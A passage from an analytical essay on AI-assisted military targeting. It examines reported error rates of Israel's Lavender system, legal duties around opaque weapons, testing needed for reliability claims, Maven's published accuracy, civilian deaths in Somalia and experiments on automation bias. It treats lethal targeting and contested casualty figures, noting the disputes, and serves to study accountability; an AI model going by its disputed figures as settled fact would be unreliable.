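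Smith's test is harder to apply. Every wrong label has some cause, such as glare, which suggests that errors need explaining. But a user told to expect one error in ten may attribute each error to the error rate, and if the model is opaque, nobody may be able to find a better explanation.

### What journalists have reported about Lavender

These questions became practical with Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the war's first weeks, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The army did so although it knew that about 10% of the identifications were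 errors by its own standard. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The army then usually attacked the targets at home, often at night with their families present.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, told netzpolitik.org in *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026) that Lavender gives every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for membership in, or closeness to, a militant group. Its training begins with a few confirmed militants and treats everyone else as unlabelled. The software then looks for people who resemble the confirmed militants, and the army can target everyone above a chosen score. They conclude that using the system leads to systematic violations of the law. Their description of its data relies on journalism, and outsiders have not been able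 to inspect the software.

The Israeli military disputes this account. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reported that in 2024 the military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary co-directed by Abraham, added anonymous testimony from 24 military and intelligence personnel. JNS's *IDF rejects 'NAZA' claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports the military's response that Lavender is a database that assists analysts and that AI has never independently selected targets. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* quotes the military's complaint that the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence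 stages, before planners, lawyers and commanders became involved.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A rule that analysts must check each target independently does not prove that they did so in October 2023, when the officers say the checks took seconds. The officers also may not have seen every later check. Public evidence does not show how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how typical the 20-second review was. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the 10% figure, which came from an internal assessment.

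### What a 10% error rate would mean

The 10% error rate presumably refers to the people on Lavender's list. Gaza has about two million inhabitants, so wrongly marking 10% of all civilians would have put about 200,000 names on the list, far more than the 37,000 reported. If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there.

The error rate near the cutoff may be much higher than the average. Suppose that 20,000 people score above 80 and that 5% of them are not militants. Lowering the cutoff to 70 adds 10,000 people, of whom 20% are not militants. The whole list then has 3,000 errors among 30,000 names, or 10%. But an officer deciding whether to attack someone with a score of 75 should use the 20% rate. The training method that Woodcock and Rehak describe makes such rates hard to measure, because it includes no confirmed civilians. Developers would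 need a separate sample of people whose status was known from other evidence.

Even an accurate score could measure the wrong thing, because the legal test is whether a person is a fighter or is directly taking part in hostilities, and closeness to an armed group does not establish either. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Human Rights Watch found military publications describing methods that use signs such as shared chat groups and repeated changes of address, but cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible.

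Those inputs differ in sensitivity. Someone who takes orders from a militant commander by phone would probably not do so if he were a civilian, but many civilians in Gaza changed address repeatedly because bombing and evacuation orders forced them to move. A score of 90 would be fairly good evidence about the individual if it were based mostly on the commander's phone orders, but closer to the rodeo attendance figures if it were based mostly on changes of address. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell which kind of evidence produced it.

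On a context-dependent reading of the law, striking junior militants at home would require more certainty than striking fighters about to attack, because strikes at home are usually less urgent. The duty to verify targets is also hard to reconcile with spending 20 seconds on each person. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. With an hour for each name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would have needed a little over five weeks. The military could reply that it did not have five weeks, since Hamas was still fighting and had killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. That reply is strongest for strikes on people who posed an immediate threat. If the military worked at that pace partly to strike more targets, the pace is a weak reason for calling further checks infeasible.

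Identification errors may also have caused the smaller part of the harm. Two of the officers alleged that early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside one junior militant, which the military denies. At a limit of 15, an army could make 100 such strikes, misidentify 10 of its targets and kill up to 1,500 bystanders. Those deaths fall under the principle of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A perfectly accurate Lavender would have prevented only the bystander deaths in the 10 strikes on misidentified targets.

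Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that judging the legality of attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result when software produces thousands of targets. His essay is openly polemical and presents as fact much that the military disputes. The argument still has force, for the same reason as the example of the organiser's 1,000 lawsuits. A commander might defend each strike by citing a 90% chance that the target was a militant, while knowing that a list of 37,000 targets would include thousands of people who were not militants.

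### Whether opacity itself can break the law

Kwik and van Engers (2021) accept in *Algorithmic fog of war* that no rule explicitly prohibits opaque AI, but argue that a state may be unable to meet its existing duties if it uses a fully opaque weapon.

Some of those duties apply before an army adopts a weapon. The law bans weapons that cannot distinguish military from civilian targets, so the state needs good evidence that a weapon will make this distinction in the conditions where the state plans to use it. Kwik and van Engers hold that a weapon is not adequately controllable if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Testers cannot list every situation in which an opaque model might fail.

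Before each attack, the commander must also estimate the expected harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, which requires knowing how the weapon will respond to its surroundings and to enemy countermeasures. Kwik and van Engers cite an American Patriot system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its designers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them and could not guard against them.

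After an unlawful attack, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and prosecute serious violations. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof that the accused knew the result would occur in the ordinary course of events. Kwik and van Engers draw a comparison with Coscia, an American trader who used an algorithm to manipulate markets. The court inferred his intent largely from testimony that he had asked for an algorithm that would do this. If the algorithm had learned to manipulate markets by itself while maximising profit, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Users of an opaque weapon could similarly be harder to convict because they did not know what it would do.

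The argument about attacks is weaker than it appears. Kwik and van Engers do not expect commanders to interpret an algorithm in the field, and they think that knowing how inputs affect its behaviour would probably be enough. Thorough testing can provide much of that knowledge for an opaque model. They also accept that the law does not require perfect accuracy, so the possibility of a strange failure cannot alone make a weapon unlawful.

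Boothby adds that commanders who respect the stated limits on use may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful. This protects those commanders but moves the problem to the officials who approved the weapon. Kwik and van Engers would want those officials to demand interpretability during development, when engineers can still find and correct faults.

The argument about investigations is stronger, since good test results do not show why a particular attack went wrong. But opacity need not prevent punishment. A commander who used a detector in fog after reading that it failed there took a known risk, even if nobody can explain the network. A failure that nobody could have foreseen is a harder case. Not every accidental death is a crime, and conventional missiles also destroy themselves and much of the evidence. But an army that cannot find the cause of a failure may have to withdraw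 the system to be sure of preventing another.

Kwik and van Engers mainly discuss physical weapons and leave out purely digital decision support, so the argument does not apply directly to Lavender. Article 57 still applies to whoever plans or decides on the attack, whatever software they use. An analyst who treats the score as a lead can verify the target without understanding the score, by finding evidence such as intercepted orders or video of the person carrying weapons. Without such evidence, an analyst who does not know what the score is based on has no way to check it.

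## How much testing a reliability claim needs

If a commander may rely on a detector only when it is right at least 90% of the time, someone has to show that it meets that standard. A few dozen good test results can be enough to support such a modest claim. No feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the reliability claimed for aviation's most critical equipment, so civil regulators also ask for other evidence. Armed forces can copy much of the regulators' method, but in war, test results are a weaker guide to how a system will perform on its next mission.

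### How aviation sets its targets

Engineers of civilian systems usually limit how often a failure may happen according to the harm it would cause. Under the American and European rules for airliners, a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people on board may occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. A failure that could destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it, however unlikely that fault is.

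European guidance explains the billion-hour figure. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident per 10 million hours from all systems combined. They then guessed, using a round number, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limits each to one per billion flight hours.

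For hardware, engineers can calculate such small rates from larger ones. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Software fails because its designers handled some input wrongly, not because it wears out, so every copy fails on that input in the same way. Aviation rules therefore prescribe how carefully engineers must develop software instead of setting a failure rate for it. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace the code to written requirements. Nobody can trace a neural network's parameters to requirements in this way, so claims about its reliability have to depend more on testing.

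### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system completes n trials without a failure, the trials support a failure rate no higher than about 3/n.

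| Failure rate to support | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours |

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 trials to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to complete 3 billion hours.

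Most claims about target detectors belong in the upper rows, where the number of trials needed is manageable. But a system that produces many outputs can fail often even if its failure rate per output is low. According to an article that SoylentNews reposted, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that pace, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean one error an hour on average.

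The rule also depends on conditions that testers can easily break. The system must stay the same throughout, the trials must resemble the cases it will meet in use, and somebody must know the right answer for each trial. The trials must also be independent, so three thousand frames of the same parked lorry provide little more evidence than one trial.

### Where testing alone runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing could not establish failure rates as low as the aviation target. As a way around this, they considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure rates, as they do with pumps. But in an earlier experiment, separately written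 programs had failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving the versions independent would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how well failure-free testing predicts future reliability. Suppose every failure rate λ seems equally plausible before the test. After t hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t × e^(−λt). The chance of another t hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λt) over that density, which is exactly 1/2. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Other good evidence, such as a very simple design, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted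 that such evidence, combined with thousands of hours of testing, could support a claim about a billion hours.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

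Commercial fleets can now cover those distances. Waymo's published data to September 2025 included 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. This is good evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would support only a claim that the death rate is at most 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Waymo also did the analysis itself and changed its software many times during those miles. But American companies must report such crashes to a federal regulator, so outsiders can check much of the record.

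### Safety cases and backups

Regulators cannot show by testing that a system fails only once in a billion hours, so they often ask for a safety case, which sets out the evidence as a structured argument. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 men in 1988. For a driverless taxi, the main claim might be that it will rarely hit pedestrians in one city. Narrower claims support it, for example that the cameras detect pedestrians in daylight and that radar will stop the car if the cameras miss someone. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately.

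A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod's long service record meant it was safe. An army that writes a safety case for a detector it already likes could make the same mistake.

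A reliability claim usually depends heavily on limiting the conditions in which the system operates. A driverless taxi confined to one mapped city needs evidence only about that city, and an army could likewise forbid a detector's use in snow, so that no evidence about snow is needed. A person or an automated monitor must then notice when the conditions no longer hold.

A simple backup can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a learned controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and an emergency brake fails in one of every 100,000 emergencies. If the brake is no more likely to fail when the controller does, both fail together once in a billion hours. Engineers could support the two figures by running the controller for 30,000 hours and the brake through 300,000 staged emergencies, many of them simulated, without a failure. But thick fog could make both systems fail. Littlewood and John Rushby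 proposed a partial answer in 2012. If the backup is so simple that it may have no faults, engineers can multiply the first system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect, without assuming that the two fail independently.

Targeting offers fewer such backups. A car can nearly always stop, and stopping is usually safe. A weapon can hold fire, but no simple device can determine when it should, because that requires knowing who is in the building. The closest equivalent is a list of protected sites, which is reliable only if it is kept up to date. The school in Minab had once stood inside the perimeter of an Iranian naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images show a wall separating the two by 2016, about ten years before the strike.

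Regulators also watch how a system performs after approval. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by then, and Waymo issued the recall only after outside complaints and a federal investigation.

### A probabilistic system that regulators accepted

ACAS X tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its predecessor uses hand-written rules that had become very hard to revise. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory designed ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) around a model of how likely different outcomes are and how bad each would be.

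The engineers describe an encounter with a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, both aircraft's climb rates and the time until they would be at the same place on the map. They use radar records of real traffic to estimate how the aircraft are likely to move in the next second, and they allow for pilots who react late. They assign a very large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to an alert or a change of instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, finds the instruction with the lowest expected penalty for every combination of numbers, and stores the results in a large table. In flight, the software estimates the current situation from its sensors and looks up the instruction. This method repeats, for a huge number of situations, the same comparison that set the threshold for striking.

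American and European standards bodies published a joint standard for ACAS X in 2018, after flight trials and a very large number of simulated encounters. Several features made it easier to accept than a target detector. The table is fixed, so engineers can inspect its advice for any situation. Aircraft follow well-known physics, and no pilot is trying to cause a collision. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, so ACAS X matters only in the rare cases when that separation has failed.

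Outside scrutiny still found situations where advice from a development version of the table could allow a near-collision. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) found them by working out mathematically which instructions were safe and comparing those with the table's. They could do this because anyone with the table can read every answer in it.

ACAS X is probabilistic, but it isn't a neural network. A version for drones uses a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into a set of small networks. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) then proved that some of these networks behave correctly across whole ranges of inputs. Each network takes only five numbers as input, whereas a camera image contains millions, and nobody can specify exactly which combinations of pixels make a tank.

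### Rules for learned systems in aircraft and medicine

Aviation regulators are moving slowly towards approving learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or share tasks with them, and in November 2025 it proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with less critical uses. At the end of 2025, neither agency had finished a general standard for certifying a neural network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

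Medical regulators have approved far more machine-learning systems than aviation regulators have. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. It authorised most of them as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which often requires no new clinical trial. The standard is lower than aviation's partly because a doctor usually reviews the output and because going without the device may mean a slower or missed diagnosis.

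An AI system's test results at one hospital have often been a poor guide to its accuracy at another. R&D World cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology that found 81% were less accurate on external data. Another review found that only 6% of publications on AI in medical imaging had included a test on external data.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future updates to a model. The plan states which parts may change, how the manufacturer will test each change and what result the new version must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An army that retrains its detectors every few weeks could use a similar plan, provided that an independent party checks the results.

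### When the task is open-ended

These rules assume that a system has a defined task. A language model may both summarise intercepts and write software, so its failure rate depends on the task. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures how success declines as tasks, mostly in software, get longer. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time.

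METR estimated in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5's 50% length was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% length was about 27 minutes. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% shortened the tasks the model could be given by a factor of almost eleven. Even 80% is below the 90% threshold for striking discussed earlier.

METR has too few tasks to measure success at 99%, and a few badly written ones could distort the result at that level. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, and it succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, then it succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × ln p / ln 0.5. For 99%, that is about h/69, or roughly four minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This is probably too generous, since the formula gives 93 minutes at 80%, while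 METR's estimate is 27. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but a buyer should still ask what success rate the advertised length is based on. The estimates are also uncertain. They also don't show how a model fails, and obvious failures do less harm than errors that look like good work.

### Why test results lose value in war

A random test measures how often a system fails when nobody is choosing the inputs. Suppose a detector misses one tank in 1,000 because an unusual pattern of netting confuses it. That is an excellent test result, but if an opponent discovers the pattern and puts the netting on every tank, the same detector may miss nearly all of them. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting.

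New surroundings cause problems even when no opponent is interfering. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026) about several cases. When the Pentagon wanted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, its staff had to collect a huge amount of new data. In trials on small unmanned boats, spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose a ship it was tracking.

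Each retrained model also needs its own test record. Testers can rerun the old tests, but if developers keep correcting a model until it passes, they gradually fit it to those tests, and passing becomes weaker evidence of how it will handle new cases. An army that replaces a model every month needs about 3,000 fresh cases each month to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000.

Outsiders can rarely check whether anyone has done this. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the Pentagon has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years and keeps its budget classified. Independent testing inside the government has also shrunk. The defence secretary halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office, according to a March 2026 Brennan Center report cited in the article reposted by SoylentNews.

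War does produce some evidence quickly. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that AI raised the strike accuracy of Ukraine's small attack drones from between 30% and 50% to about 80%. Pilots can often see on video whether a drone hit its target, so a large record can accumulate within weeks, but it is much harder to see whether the target was the right one.

### Maven's published accuracy

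The public record on Maven consists of a few isolated figures. Several come from Manson's book, which Kraus reviewed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites the book at second hand. In 2024, Manson also reported for Bloomberg on a comparison between Maven and human analysts.

| Period | Conditions | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
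| December 2017 | Drone video, a week into combat trials | about 80% accuracy | Trajectory Magazine |
| From December 2017 | Early use in Somalia | more than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First generation of models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Published 2024 | Tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps | about 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Bloomberg |

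A detector that found 80 of 100 vehicles and also raised 120 false alarms would match both of the first two rows, even though they seem to conflict. The published figures rarely make clear whether they measure the share of vehicles found or the share of detections that were right, or how many trials they are based on. An 80% result from 50 images would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 66% and 90%.

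Developers can also raise accuracy by making the task easier. Manson explained in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft, one of Maven's suppliers, at one point gave up on finer categories and had its algorithm label only "people" and "vehicles". The Pentagon had hoped to tell men, women and children apart. Labeling a child as a person is correct but doesn't help make the distinction that the law requires.

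An accuracy test for vehicle detection does not measure whether a detected vehicle is a correct target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the test would still count this detection as a success.

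The figures are old, and Manson warned Democracy Now! that early cases do not represent today's algorithms. She said the algorithms began to improve during American support for Ukraine, where in one case Ukrainian forces hit a Russian missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans passed on its location. This is encouraging, but nobody has published how many such reports were wrong. In the only published comparison, the machine did worse than humans by 24 percentage points, although Kraus reports that one Maven team member told Manson "the machine can't be worse than a human".

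### Civilian deaths in Somalia

When accuracy figures are missing, researchers can look at outcomes. Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, published such an analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017.

Bot Mutiny reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Local reports described civilian harm in about one in seven strikes before Maven's arrival and more than one in five afterwards.

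Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, so it may have contributed to the deaths from additional strikes even where its detections were right.

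The share of harmful strikes rose from about 9 of 64 (one in seven) to about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five), but the rise could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap that large would still appear in roughly one comparison in four or five.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which, according to The Intercept (2020), lifted President Obama's "near certainty" rule there. Commanders had mostly been able to target only suspected members of the armed group Al-Shabaab who threatened the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive let them kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less consultation beforehand. Looser rules alone could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike.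 They took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so Airwars' "before" period includes months under both sets of rules. Counting from March 2017 would help separate the effect of the new rules from that of Maven.

It is also unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven. Its boxes flickered on and off from one frame to the next, which distracted the people watching the video. Kraus writes that the special operators found the software useless, disconnected it, and began using it again only after a contractor came to help. So some of the strikes in the "after" period probably took place without it.

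The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars (2017) grades an incident as "fair" when at least two credible sources report it and the accused force was confirmed or likely to have acted nearby. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that reach this grade or that the US has confirmed. The US military has confirmed 5 deaths. The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in only four years, so it seems to include incidents with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has revised its records. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* adds that other forces may have carried out some strikes attributed to the United States.

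Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That is a fair reading, but the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm. Maven's supporters have no better evidence. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, in which Maven played no part, one Maven team member wrote that the ten victims would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone video sooner, but nobody has tested that claim.

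A better study would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon has the records for this, and it rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

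## How closely people's reliance follows an AI system's reliability

Testers can measure how often a detector is right, but when it supports human decisions, the number of wrong strikes also depends on which outputs people follow. In experiments, people have followed a lot of bad advice from computers and rejected a lot of good advice.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the research, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help people achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behavior, and from trustworthiness, which is how capable the system is. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on.

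In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

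Automation bias is a form of misuse. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which are common when designers ignore the base rate. An operator whose detector raises about five false alarms for every true one, as in the earlier example, might understandably start ignoring them, even though each alarm is still worth checking.

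It can be hard to tell afterwards whether people relied on a system too much or too little. Wood blames the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 partly on the Vincennes crew's overconfidence in the ship's combat system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew may have trusted the system in general but misread or ignored what it displayed.

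### A hundred recommendations

Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 80 right. Two operators each follow 80 of the labels and reverse the other 20.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when right | 64 | 76 |
| Followed when wrong | 16 | 4 |
| Rejected when right | 16 | 4 |
| Rejected when wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Final answers correct | 68 | 92 |

Both operators follow the software 80% of the time, which matches its accuracy, and both might give the same answers to a questionnaire about trust. But A follows 80% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones, so A cannot tell them apart. Following every label would have given A more correct answers, 80 in total. B does better than the software because B rejects most of the wrong labels.

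Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and capability, and resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They say trust has temporal specificity if it changes from moment to moment as the system's capability does, for instance when fog comes in.

Researchers can therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, which is 80% for A and 20% for B. Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that they reject, which is 20% for A and 5% for B. An army would also need to count false "military" and false "civilian" labels separately, because following each does a different kind of harm.

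Agreement with the software does not prove reliance, because an operator might have chosen the same label without help. Many experimenters therefore ask people for an answer first, then show them the advice and count how often they change their minds. But people may be more reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. Unlike these participants, Maven users see the yellow box together with the picture and may never form their own opinion.

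### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used this method in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking the people in each one as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

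The robot said that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. It disagreed in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not the participant was right. In the first experiment, with 135 participants at a university, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed, and accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 American adults online, people reversed their identification in 67.3% of such rounds, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

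The published figures allow a rough version of the table above. If first answers in the first experiment were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as in the others, about 72 of every 100 were right. People reversed about 38 of those 72 and about 20 of the 28 wrong answers, so they were somewhat more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. The same calculation for the second experiment suggests that they reversed right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, although Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite for both experiments. How the reversals divided between right and wrong answers is therefore uncertain, but they clearly reduced accuracy by a large amount.

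Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot didn't deserve the trust. But many of the participants' reversals were reasonable given what they believed. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If a robot is right 80% of the time, a person is right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, the robot will be right in about 61% of their disagreements. Participants could not easily discover that this robot was answering at random, because nobody told them which answers were correct. It disagreed with them in six of 12 rounds, while a robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed in four or five. Their mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent.

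People also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed or disagreed at random. Similarly, an analyst who already suspects someone could become more confident after seeing a high score that adds no information.

Participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed by text, and 67.9% when an expressive humanoid disagreed.

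### Knowledge of AI and military training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use features such as tail shape to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

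People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest. Few people were at the upper end, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

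Changing an answer on an algorithm's advice can be reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Among those who had done badly in practice, changes made on an algorithm's advice were improvements only about half the time for people with little background in AI, but nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

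Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. Average trust in AI was almost the same in both groups, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. But the cadets relied on it less, changing their answers after 14% of recommendations, compared with 23% for the public.

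The cadets were also less likely to follow bad advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the estimated chance of switching to the algorithm's wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets changed their minds nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. It would be one in real life, where testing tends to separate better systems from worse ones, but in this experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one.

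Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. They still followed bad advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this difference. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested.

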